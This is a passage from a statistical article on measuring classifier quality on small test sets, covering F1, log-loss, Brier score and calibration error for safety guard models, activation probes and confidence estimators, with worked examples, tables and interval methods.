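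| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 74.6 | 11.9 | 0.40 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7 | 16.1 | 0.51 |

LLaDA-Guard leads on all three measures, though it beats WildGuard by less than 0.1 points in F1. The ranking of the other classifiers depends on the measure. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma 27B have almost the same log-loss, but their F1 values are 83.2% and 35.7%. ShieldGemma 27B's F1 is low because it flags very little at a cut-off of 0.5. The comparison somewhat favors ShieldGemma 27B because the log-loss and ECE averages include an extra dataset of harmless prompts that the F1 average leaves out.

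Classifiers with similar ECEs can also have very different log-losses. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have nearly equal ECEs, but Llama Guard 4's log-loss is more than three times as high, and far worse than the 0.693 it would get by scoring everything 0.5. Its Brier score is only 0.127, so a limited number of extremely confident mistakes probably account for most of the log-loss.

F1 and ECE agreed more closely within single datasets. The guard with the best F1 had the lowest ECE on only one of six datasets, but on the other five its ECE was within 1.5 points of the lowest. The study gives no confidence intervals, and gaps this small could easily be noise.

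Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, does give intervals. He tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven datasets, with harmful and harmless items in equal numbers. F1 here is the average over the two classes:

| Model | F1 (%) | ECE (%), with 95% interval | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.4 | 16.8 (14.8–18.8) | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3 | 19.5 (17.5–21.6) | 2.44 |
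| Mistral-7B | 73.3 | 19.7 (17.5–22.2) | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 63.9 | 12.7 (10.5–15.3) | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 36.8 (34.3–39.5) | 1.42 |

Someone choosing by log-loss would pick OLMo, which misses 54% of the harmful items, and would rank Gemma below a model that flags 85% of the harmless ones. None of the five beats a constant score of 0.5 on log-loss. The best-fitting temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, so all the models' logits were much too large. Hu fitted these temperatures on half of the pooled items and tested them on the other half, where they cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This is a much larger improvement than the XSTest temperatures gave, probably because both halves came from the same datasets.

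Unfamiliar formats can worsen both F1 and calibration. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on records of AI agents using tools and on safety policies absent from their training data. Every public guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three such datasets. Retraining a small guard on the same cases written in several formats raised its average F1 by 45 points and lowered its average ECE by 35 points.

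Small changes to training can improve F1 while making calibration worse. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a method for making guards more robust to changes in wording. On BeaverTails, the version of the method that uses a median gave Llama Guard 3 8B an F1 of 74.8% and an ECE of 24.9%, compared with 74.7% and 22.9% for the version that uses a mean. Ranking by F1 would select the median version for a gain of 0.1 points, even though its ECE is two points worse.

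Guards that reason before giving a verdict may produce scores that are hard to use. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that only outputs a label had an ECE of 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall because so few scores lay between the extremes.

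### Classifiers that read activations

Instead of running a separate guard, a developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a language model computes as it processes text (its activations). *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that such probes mostly underestimated the stakes of conversations relative to GPT-4o's judgments. Most of the fine-tuned and prompted models it compared them with were also poorly calibrated.

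Adding information to a probe can improve its ranking but harm its calibration. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested monitors for a particular kind of reasoning error in language models. Adding other features to an activation monitor raised its AUC from 0.760 to 0.772, but also raised its ECE from 10.4% to 17.1%. Some monitors don't produce probabilities. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compare raw logits with a cut-off chosen on harmless examples, so ECE doesn't apply to them directly.

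The largest comparison of this kind concerns correctness and not safety. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 answers with their reasoning from six models and tested more than ten ways to predict whether an answer is right. Their main chart plots calibration against AUC, but they also report F1:

| Method | F1 (%) | ECE (%) | Wrong answers recognised |
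|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (ETTIN) | 69.8 | 16.0 | 29% |
| ETTIN with a layer for reasoning steps | 69.3 | 14.8 | 28% |
| Model's own stated confidence | 67.1 | 27.9 | 14% |
| Simple graph network on activations | 64.5 | 15.0 | 43% |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between separating right from wrong answers and calibration. The trade-off is slight among the top methods, where the second ETTIN version loses half a point of F1 but has the best ECE of all. It is larger for the model's own stated confidence, which has the third-best F1 of the ten methods in the main results but the worst ECE. Its F1 is high largely because it accepts most answers as correct, which raises F1 when most answers are correct.

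### Test sets with too many harmful items

The share of unsafe items in Liu and colleagues' datasets ranges from 13% to 100%. If a far smaller share of a chatbot's prompts is harmful, both F1 and ECE will change, even if the guard scores each kind of prompt exactly as before.

Hu reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items, so we can estimate the effect. On his balanced data, Gemma beats Qwen on both F1 and ECE. But Gemma raises more false alarms, and its ECE on harmless items is 26.4%, compared with 13.9% for Qwen. If only 1% of items were harmful, Qwen would beat Gemma on both measures, with an overall ECE of about 14% compared with about 26%, and an F1 for the harmful class of about 9% compared with about 6%.

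## How noisy are F1 and log-loss on a few hundred examples?

With 200 test items, 20 of them positive, a measured F1 of 0.80 is consistent with true values from about 0.64 to 0.90. The noise in log-loss varies more between classifiers. If models A and B from the 20-item example kept the same error rates on 200 items, the 95% interval for log-loss would run from 0.40 to 0.98 for model A and from 0.42 to 0.58 for model B.

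The true value of F1 or log-loss is the score the classifier would get on unlimited data of the same kind. A method for computing 95% intervals should produce an interval that contains the true value for 95% of test sets. The method's coverage is the percentage of test sets for which it actually does. If its coverage is 80%, it misses the true value for 20% of test sets, four times as often as it should.

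### Why the number of positives matters most

Recall depends only on the positive items. Suppose a classifier finds 16 of the 20 positives, for a measured recall of 0.80. The textbook interval for a share p̂ of *m* items, called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / m)

which gives 0.62 to 0.98. This formula works badly when *m* is small or the share is close to 0 or 1. If the classifier had found all 20 positives, the interval would have had no width at all, as if a recall of 1 were certain. The Wilson interval instead keeps every true recall *p* that satisfies

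|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

The 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from 0.58 to 0.92 when a classifier finds 16 of 20 positives, and from 0.84 to 1 when it finds all 20. The 180 negatives don't affect either interval, so a test set of 2,000 items with 20 positives would measure recall no more precisely.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, therefore plans the size of a test set by counting positives. These are the numbers needed for a 95% interval of a given width, using a close relative of the Wilson interval. The last column assumes that a tenth of the items are positive:

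| True recall | Positives for ±0.10 | Positives for ±0.05 | Items for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 0.80 | 61 | 245 | 2,450 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 145 | 1,450 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 93 | 930 |

The same figures hold for precision if one counts the items that the classifier labels positive.

F1 behaves in a similar way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, derive its approximate standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true value. With P positive items and L items labelled positive, it is

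standard error of F1 = √( F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (P + L) )

The size of the test set does not appear in the formula. In the table, each classifier has a precision and a recall of 0.80:

| Items | Positives | TP / FP / FN | F1 | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 16 / 4 / 4 | 0.80 | 0.069 | 0.64–0.90 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 16 / 4 / 4 | 0.80 | 0.069 | 0.64–0.90 |
| 200 | 100 | 80 / 20 / 20 | 0.80 | 0.031 | 0.73–0.85 |

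The 1,800 extra items in the second row are all true negatives, which aren't used to calculate F1, so they don't narrow its interval. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.05 at this level of F1 takes roughly 150 positives.

### Intervals for F1

The Wilson formula applies to recall because recall is a simple proportion, in which each positive item is either found or missed. It doesn't apply directly to F1, which counts every true positive twice and divides by P + L, a total that depends on how many items the classifier labels positive.

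Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, found a way around this. Leave out the true negatives and take the share of true positives among the remaining items:

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

J is a simple proportion, and F1 = 2J / (1 + J) increases with J, so one can compute the Wilson interval for J and convert its endpoints to F1. With 16 true positives, 4 false positives and 4 false negatives, J is 0.667, its interval is 0.467 to 0.820, and the interval for F1 is 0.64 to 0.90. The table above uses this method.

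Lam and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated test sets in each of several settings. With 25 items per test set, at least half of them positive on average, its intervals contained the true F1 95% of the time. The simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors did so only 90% to 93% of the time, and in one setting 23% of its intervals extended beyond the possible range of 0 to 1. With 100 items, the simpler method's intervals contained the true F1 94% of the time.

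They also applied it to a fine-tuned BERT model that identifies suggestions in software forum posts. The test set had 833 items but only 87 positives. F1 was 0.740, with an interval from 0.669 to 0.801, so a developer could not reliably tell that model from one with a true F1 of 0.70 or 0.78.

The bootstrap is a more general method. We draw 200 items at random, with replacement, from a test set of 200, so some items appear several times and others not at all. We compute F1 on this resample and repeat the procedure a few thousand times. The percentile bootstrap uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these F1 scores as the ends of the interval. It needs no formula for the standard error, and it allows for variation in the number of positives between test sets.

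But resampling can't produce a kind of error that the test set doesn't contain. If the true recall is 0.95 and there are 20 positives, the classifier finds all of them in 36% of test sets. Every resample then has a recall of 1, so both ends of the interval are 1 and it misses the true value. In Anglin's simulations of this case, coverage was 66%, close to the 64% expected if this were the only problem.

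To fix this, Anglin adds one true positive, one false positive, one false negative and one true negative to the test set before resampling. These four invented items pull F1 slightly towards 0.5 and matter less as the test set grows. Anglin compared this adjusted bootstrap with the percentile bootstrap for F1, with 10% of items positive and with precision and recall between 0.50 and 0.95. The percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 items, and was often still below 95% with 100 to 300. The adjusted version was almost always at 95%.

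Bowyer and colleagues also found that percentile bootstrap intervals for F1 contain the true value too rarely on test sets of up to 100 items. They prefer a Bayesian interval, which adds one to each of the same four counts and draws many sets of true proportions that could plausibly have produced them. The percentiles of the resulting F1 values form the interval, and its coverage stayed close to the target. Anglin's bootstrap makes the same addition to the counts, so it makes sense that both work.

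Even for accuracy, error bars need some care on small test sets. Bowyer and colleagues simulated models with true accuracies anywhere between 0 and 1. On 100 items, the usual 95% error bars, which rely on a normal approximation, missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did better and are no harder to compute.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, a large study, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results for the percentile bootstrap. They took 19 models and 12 classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs, and drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. For accuracy on 10 cases, typical coverage was about 95% for the Wilson interval and 91% for the percentile bootstrap. The bootstrap reached 94% by about 50 cases. For balanced accuracy, which averages recall over the classes,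 it needed three times as many cases to reach that level. André and colleagues conclude that the percentile bootstrap is the most robust method across the measures they tried.

This conflicts with Anglin's advice, but probably much of the difference comes from prevalence, since André and colleagues report typical results over many tasks and Anglin looked only at rare positives. When the bootstrap failed badly in the imaging study, the data were usually imbalanced. On test sets of 50 cases, all the failures for accuracy and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy came from imbalanced datasets. The study also compared the percentile bootstrap only with other standard methods, not with Anglin's adjusted version. For F1 with a few dozen positives, the adjusted bootstrap or Lam and colleagues' interval is the safer choice.

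An interval can have good coverage and still be wide. In the imaging study, about 250 cases were typically needed for a classification measure's interval to have a total width of 0.1.

### The standard error of log-loss

Log-loss is an average over items, so its standard error is simpler:

standard error = (standard deviation of the item losses) / √n

The 95% interval is the average loss plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for any loss that can be averaged over separate test items, including the Brier score.

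For a classifier whose items have only two possible losses, the standard deviation is the difference between the losses times √(share right × share wrong). On 200 items, half of them positive, models A and B would have these results:

- A: 6.907 × √(0.9 × 0.1) / √200 = 0.147
- B: 1.386 × √(0.8 × 0.2) / √200 = 0.039

| | F1 (standard error) | Log-loss (standard error) | Brier score (standard error) |
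|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 (0.022) | 0.692 (0.147) | 0.100 (0.021) |
| Model B | 0.80 (0.031) | 0.500 (0.039) | 0.160 (0.017) |

Model A's F1 is less noisy than model B's because A makes fewer mistakes, but its log-loss is nearly four times as noisy. One more or one fewer confident mistake changes A's log-loss by 0.035. These standard errors apply to each model separately. Comparing two models on the same items requires the standard error of their paired differences.

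Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues distinguish the error of one trained model from the average error of all the models that a training method might produce. A confidence interval from a single test set describes only the first. If a developer retrains the model with another random seed, the new model's error may fall outside that interval even if nothing went wrong.

### Rare confident errors

Model A's confident errors at least show up in the test set, since a tenth of its items are of this kind. The standard error is much less trustworthy when such errors are rare. Suppose that a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.001 on 0.5% of all items. These errors add 0.005 × 6.908 = 0.035 to its true log-loss. A test set of 200 items contains one of them on average, but the chance that it contains none is

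0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.37

In 37% of test sets, no such errors occur, so this part of the log-loss is missing. Another 26% contain two or more, which makes the measured log-loss too high by at least 0.035, apart from the noise in the other items.

A test set with none of the rare errors underestimates the standard error as well as the average loss. If the other 99.5% of items have an average loss of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the true log-loss is 0.234 and its true standard error on 200 items is 0.040. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from the rare errors. Without them, the estimated standard error is about 0.021, so the interval is about half as wide as it should be and its centre is too low. Such an interval misses the true log-loss about a third of the time. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because no resample can contain an error that the test set lacks.

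A developer who sees no confident errors in 200 items still can't rule out a true rate of 1.5%, because a classifier with that rate would make none in 200 items about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Confident errors at that rate would add 0.10 to the log-loss. A log-loss of 0.20 on 200 items with no confident errors is therefore weaker evidence than its standard error suggests.

When a few items dominate the log-loss, they are worth reading because some may be mislabelled. Checking the five highest-loss items in a test set of 200 takes only minutes. The check should cover every candidate model's worst items, since correcting labels only among one model's worst items would favour that model.

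### Infinite losses and clipping

If a classifier gives the true class a probability of exactly 0 on even one example, the log-loss of the whole test set is infinite. In theory, the sigmoid function never reaches 0 or 1, but computers round its output. In 32-bit arithmetic, a logit above about 17 becomes a score of exactly 1. In the 16-bit formats common in language models, the threshold is somewhere between 5 and 9. A negative example with a score of exactly 1 has an infinite loss.

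The best remedy is to compute the loss from the logit *z* before any rounding. The loss on a misclassified item is then ln(1 + e^|z|), which is finite. For example, a misclassified item with a logit of 30 has a loss of about 30.

If only the scores are available, developers usually clip them. They choose a small number ε, raise all scores below ε to ε, and lower all scores above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. No item can then have a loss above −ln ε. The choice of ε can matter a great deal on a small test set:

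| ε | Largest possible loss | Added to the log-loss of 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.035 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.1 | 0.081 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.173 |

Two evaluations of the same scores can therefore report quite different log-losses if they use different values of ε and the scores include one confident error. All candidates need the same ε, and the developer should fix it before looking at the test results. Clipping at a value as high as 0.001 also changes what log-loss measures. Scores of 0.000001 and 0.0009 get the same loss, so log-loss is no longer strictly proper in that range. This is not a problem if the deployed system also uses the clipped scores, because the test then measures the probabilities that users will get.

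The Brier score needs no clipping, since one error adds at most 1/200 = 0.005 to the average of 200 items. The standard deviation of losses between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so the standard error on 200 items is at most about 0.035, while log-loss has no such limit.

Dividing each standard error by the loss of a constant score of 0.5, which is 0.693 for log-loss and 0.25 for the Brier score, puts the noise in the two measures on a common scale. For model A this gives 21% for log-loss and 8% for the Brier score, and for model B it gives 6% and 7%. The Brier score is thus much less noisy for a classifier that makes extreme mistakes, but not for one with moderate scores. The drawback is that the rare errors in the example above add only 0.005 to the Brier score, so they would barely affect it even in a very large test set.

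### Cut-offs tuned on the test items

F1 has another weakness on small test sets if the developer chooses the cut-off on the same items. Take the classifier with 16 true positives, 4 false positives and 4 false negatives at a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose that two of the missed positives score 0.47 and 0.44, and that the next item down is a negative with a score of 0.41. Moving the cut-off to 0.43 turns both misses into true positives:

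F1 = 36 / (36 + 4 + 2) = 0.857

Two items raised F1 by almost six points. On new data, some of the items with scores between 0.43 and 0.5 will be negative. If half of them are, the same threshold change adds one true positive and one false positive on average, and F1 is about 34/42 = 0.810. Most of the gain came from how three items happened to be ordered by score.

Picking the best of many cut-offs, like picking the best of twenty versions of a model, makes the winner's measured F1 too high on average, and by more when there are few positives. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the developer had fixed the cut-off in advance.

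Choosing the cut-off on validation data removes the bias. If there are too few labels for a separate validation set, the developer can divide the items into ten parts, choose a cut-off on nine of them, apply it to the tenth, and repeat this for each part. The developer can then compute F1 from the combined counts, and no item will have influenced the cut-off applied to it.

The validation data should also have about the same share of positives as the test data. In the forum dataset that Lam and colleagues used, half of the validation items were suggestions, but only a tenth of the test items were. When positives are common, a low cut-off lowers precision only a little, so a cut-off tuned for F1 on that validation set would be too low for the test set and would cause many false alarms.

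Log-loss and the Brier score avoid this problem because they don't use a cut-off. But they also become too optimistic if a developer fits a temperature on the test items.

### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the test items are independent. Often they are not. A test set may contain thirty messages from the same user or ten versions of the same jailbreak, and a classifier that fails on one of them will often fail on the others. The design effect measures how much this raises the variance:

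design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of items per group, and ρ is the share of the total variance in performance that lies between groups. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.1, 200 items from 20 users are equivalent to about 105 independent items, and 200 items from 4 users are equivalent to about 34.

In Anglin's simulation, each person wrote about 30 texts, ρ was about 0.11 and true performance was 0.90. This gives a design effect of about 4.2, so intervals that ignore the grouping by person are half as wide as they should be, and their coverage was about 65%. Using the effective sample size, with a further correction for the small number of people, raised coverage to about 95%.

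For F1, Anglin recommends a hierarchical bootstrap, which first resamples people and then resamples texts within each person. With 20 people, its confidence intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% when only people were resampled. Both versions added an invented person with one success and one failure, which for F1 means one item in each cell of the confusion matrix. When people wrote only about three texts each, resampling people alone was enough.

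Examples in the same group can be far more alike than the texts in that simulation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small language model on school mathematics problems built from templates, with different names and numbers in each version. Differences between templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance. The standard deviation of measured accuracy was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. Intervals that assumed independence hardly changed in width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

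Resampling whole templates raised the coverage to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from earlier data on other problems and widening the interval by the square root of the design effect. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was only about 0.03. Examples that look related may therefore be only weakly correlated, so the developer has to measure ρ.

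Grouping makes log-loss noisiest when confident errors are grouped too. Suppose again that a classifier makes confident errors on 0.5% of all items, but that these errors now affect whole templates, and that the 200 test items come from 20 templates with ten versions each. The chance of seeing no confident errors rises from 37% to 0.995²⁰ = 90%. In most of the remaining test sets, one template contributes ten confident errors, which raise the log-loss by 0.35.

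## Why does a small test set make calibration look worse than it is?

ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between stated and observed frequencies, and chance produces such gaps even when the scores are right. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, a frequency that is too high in one bin can't cancel one that is too low in another. A perfectly calibrated classifier with scores near 0.8 therefore gets an average ECE of about 0.07 on 200 items in ten bins, although its true ECE is 0. Chance usually adds less to the ECE of an overconfident classifier, so on a small test set such a classifier can get a lower ECE than a calibrated one.

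### How chance gaps add up

Suppose that a classifier is perfectly calibrated and all its scores are close to *p*. A developer sorts *n* test items by score and divides them into *B* bins of equal size, so each bin holds n/B items. The share of positives in a bin then varies around *p* with a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / (n/B) ) = √( B p(1 − p) / n )

If this share roughly follows a normal distribution, its average distance from *p* is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. The expected gap is the same in every bin, so the average over the bins is

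expected ECE ≈ √( 2B p(1 − p) / (πn) )

For p = 0.8 this gives:

| Test items | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The true value is 0 in every cell. Halving the bias takes four times as many items. More data doesn't help if the developer adds bins at the same rate, because the formula depends only on the number of items per bin. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves more generally that if the number of items per bin stays bounded while the bins get narrower, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier stays above some positive number, however large the test set.

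Measured ECE also varies between test sets. With 200 items in ten bins, its standard deviation in this example is about 0.018, so a perfectly calibrated classifier will quite often show an ECE of 0.09.

### How the bias can reverse a ranking

Under the confidence version of ECE, a classifier that has a confidence of about 0.8 on every item and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A second classifier that has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 95% of the time has a true ECE of 0.04.

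With 20 items per bin, the first classifier, which is calibrated, has an expected gap of 0.070. The second's gap is 0.01 in a bin with no mistakes, 0.04 with one and 0.09 with two. Its expected gap, averaged over all possible numbers of mistakes according to how often each occurs, is 0.047. If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, the calibrated one will have the higher ECE on about five out of six test sets of 200 items. On 2,000 items, the expected ECE is 0.023 for the calibrated classifier and 0.040 for the second, so the ranking is correct.

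The second classifier has less noise partly because its accuracy is closer to 1, which makes p(1 − p) smaller. Minderer and colleagues derive the same effect for squared gaps, where the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The other reason is that the second classifier has a real gap of 0.04, so chance often changes the size of the measured gap without changing its direction, and errors that widen the gap partly cancel errors that narrow it. For the calibrated classifier, every chance error widens the gap.

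A small test set therefore inflates large ECEs much less than small ones. Hu measured ECEs of 13% to 37% for language models used as moderators, on about 1,400 items, and values that large can't be mostly noise. But noise could easily account for most of a one- or two-point difference between two well-calibrated classifiers.

### Simulations with realistic scores

Real classifiers don't give every item nearly the same score. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and used them to generate artificial test sets with a known calibration error. They measured the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ordinary ECE does, so their figures can't be compared directly with the table above.

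In one simulation, researchers gave a perfectly calibrated model the confidence scores of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They then drew a million test sets of 200 items and measured calibration error using 15 bins of equal width, the most common choice. The measured error was systematically well above the true error of 0. In other simulations with 200 items, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. Even with 5,000 items, the measured error of a perfectly calibrated model could be as high as 2%.

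Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of items, gave less bias than equal-width bins because most of these networks' scores are close to 1. Under the score distribution fitted to the CIFAR-10 network, about 187 of 200 items would fall in the top equal-width bin, leaving 13 for the other fourteen bins. An item with a score of 0.8 that is alone in its bin produces a gap of 0.2 if the classifier is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, which averages 0.32 even with perfect calibration. Thirteen such items would add about 0.02 to ordinary ECE. Equal-mass bins put these items together, so their errors partly cancel.

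The advantage was smaller for networks with less skewed scores, and it can disappear. If all scores are close to 0.8, they fall into only one or two equal-width bins, and the expected ECE on 200 items is 0.02 to 0.03 instead of 0.07.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose ECE-sweep, a way to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as the share of correct predictions rises from each bin to the next. A dip probably reflects noise, since a reasonable classifier should be right more often when its confidence is higher.

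They then tested whether the bias affects the choice between three recalibration methods: temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin) and isotonic regression (which fits a step function that never falls). Choosing the method with the lowest standard ECE found the best one for only 3 of the 10 networks, about as many as choosing at random would, compared with 7 when using ECE-sweep.

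Ten networks are a small sample, and the comparison may favour ECE-sweep. The researchers judged the methods against curves fitted to each network's results, and both the curves and ECE-sweep are based on the assumption that accuracy rises with confidence.

### How bins can hide miscalibration

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose one bin contains 100 items scored 0.72, of which 90 are positive, and 100 items scored 0.78, of which 60 are positive. The average score and the share of positives are both 0.75, so the bin's gap is 0, although both groups' scores are off by 0.18.

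On unlimited data, binning can therefore only lower the measured error. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove this in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* and show that, for any choice of bins, there are cases where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also found signs of the problem in an ImageNet classifier that they had recalibrated and tested on 25,000 images. Its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Extra bins also add noise, which may explain some of that increase.

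*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes the choice of bins as a trade-off between these two errors. Once the bins are narrow enough to reveal a given miscalibration, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting it. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the size of the test set, but also depends on the scores and on the true calibration error, which the developer doesn't know. For perfectly calibrated models with evenly spread scores, four or fewer bins gave the least bias.

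Where the bin boundaries fall also matters when many items share a few scores. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to state its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Most of the scores it gave were values such as 90, 95 or 100. Switching from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because it moved large blocks of answers from one bin to another.

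### Subtracting the noise

Squared gaps are easier to correct than absolute ones because there is a simple formula for how much chance adds to them. If a bin holds n_b items and the true frequency is *q*, the observed frequency has a variance of q(1 − q)/n_b. On average, noise adds exactly this amount to the squared gap. A developer can estimate it from the bin itself and subtract it:

squared calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × [ (o_b − s_b)² − o_b(1 − o_b) / (n_b − 1) ]

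where o_b is the share of positives in bin b and s_b is the average score. Bröcker published this correction in a climate journal in 2012, and Ferro and Fricker published it in a meteorology journal the same year.

In a bin with 20 items, an average score of 0.8 and 14 positives, the squared gap is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.010, and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3 / 19 = 0.011. Subtracting the correction gives a value slightly below 0, so a gap of ten percentage points in this bin is no evidence of miscalibration.

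The correction also restores the right order, on average, for the two classifiers compared earlier. These are their expected results on 200 items in ten bins:

| | True ECE | Measured ECE | Squared error, uncorrected | Squared error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.8, right 80% | 0 | 0.070 | 0.0080 | 0 |
| Confidence 0.99, right 95% | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.0016 |

But the corrected values are still noisy. The first classifier's value has a standard deviation of about 0.004 across test sets, more than twice the difference between the two classifiers. On 200 items, the correction removes the bias against the calibrated classifier but can't reliably show which classifier is better.

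Kumar and colleagues worked out how many items are needed to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its true value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number is proportional to the number of bins, *B*, without the correction and to √B with it. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore takes about 100 times as many items without the correction and 10 times as many with it. Each bin adds a bias of about 1/n, so *B* bins add about B/n. The errors that remain after the correction are as likely to be too high as too low, so they partly cancel and their sum grows only with √B.

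Their proof assumes a classifier that gives only *B* different scores, so it doesn't cover errors hidden inside bins. It also requires that no score be too rare. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate was closer to the true value than the uncorrected one, especially with few items or many bins. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2021) tested the correction on artificial data where the classifier output the true probabilities. The uncorrected estimate was clearly too high, while the corrected one was much closer to 0.

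The corrected estimate and ECE-sweep both did better than standard ECE, but which of them had less bias depended on the model. With the realistic scores and calibration curves that Roelofs and colleagues simulated, ECE-sweep had about 30% less bias than the corrected estimate with equal-mass bins. For perfectly calibrated models, the corrected estimate had less bias.

Ordinary ECE has no equally simple correction, though Kumar and colleagues suggest an approximate one. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting the data. It uses one part to find where the scores are too high or too low, and the other to measure how far off they are in those directions. If the first part gives the wrong direction for some scores, their measured gap tends to be negative, which lowers the estimate instead of raising it. Splitting a small test set has the drawback of leaving even fewer items for each step.

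### Telling noise from miscalibration

A developer can also estimate the ECE that noise alone would produce. To do this, the developer keeps the classifier's scores, gives each item a random label that is positive with probability equal to its score, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated classifier with these scores would get. Lane describes a closely related method, consistency resampling, which also resamples the scores. For the calibrated classifier with scores near 0.8, about 95% of the simulated ECEs on 200 items would be below 0.10, so a measured ECE of 0.08 would be no reason to think the classifier is miscalibrated.

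It would not prove good calibration either, because a test on a small set can miss substantial calibration errors. In simulations with evenly spread scores, Roelofs and colleagues found that with fewer than 500 items, a test could reliably detect the true error only if it was above 10%. Detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 items. Both percentages are again the square root of the average squared gap.

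A confidence interval shows how low or high the true calibration error could plausibly be, but the ordinary bootstrap doesn't work well here. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) simulated test sets of 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals contained the true error far too rarely when that error was small. This is probably because each resample repeats some items, and copies of the same item always miss in the same direction, which looks like real miscalibration.

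Sun and colleagues instead derive an interval from the corrected squared error. The random error in this estimate shrinks faster as the test set grows if the classifier is perfectly calibrated than if it is miscalibrated, and their method allows for both cases. The intervals had about the right coverage even with 100 items. The theory assumes that the true frequency changes smoothly with the score.

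The choice of interval can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues' interval ran from 0 to 8.3%. They read this as suggesting that the model is calibrated, but the interval also includes considerable errors, so the data don't settle the question.

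### What a guarantee costs

All these methods rely on an assumption about how the true frequency changes with the score. Without one, there could be errors between neighbouring scores that no test set would detect. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) looks for the weakest assumptions that still allow a guaranteed upper limit on the true ECE. One such assumption is that the true frequency doesn't go up and down too much in total, which holds if it never falls as the score rises.

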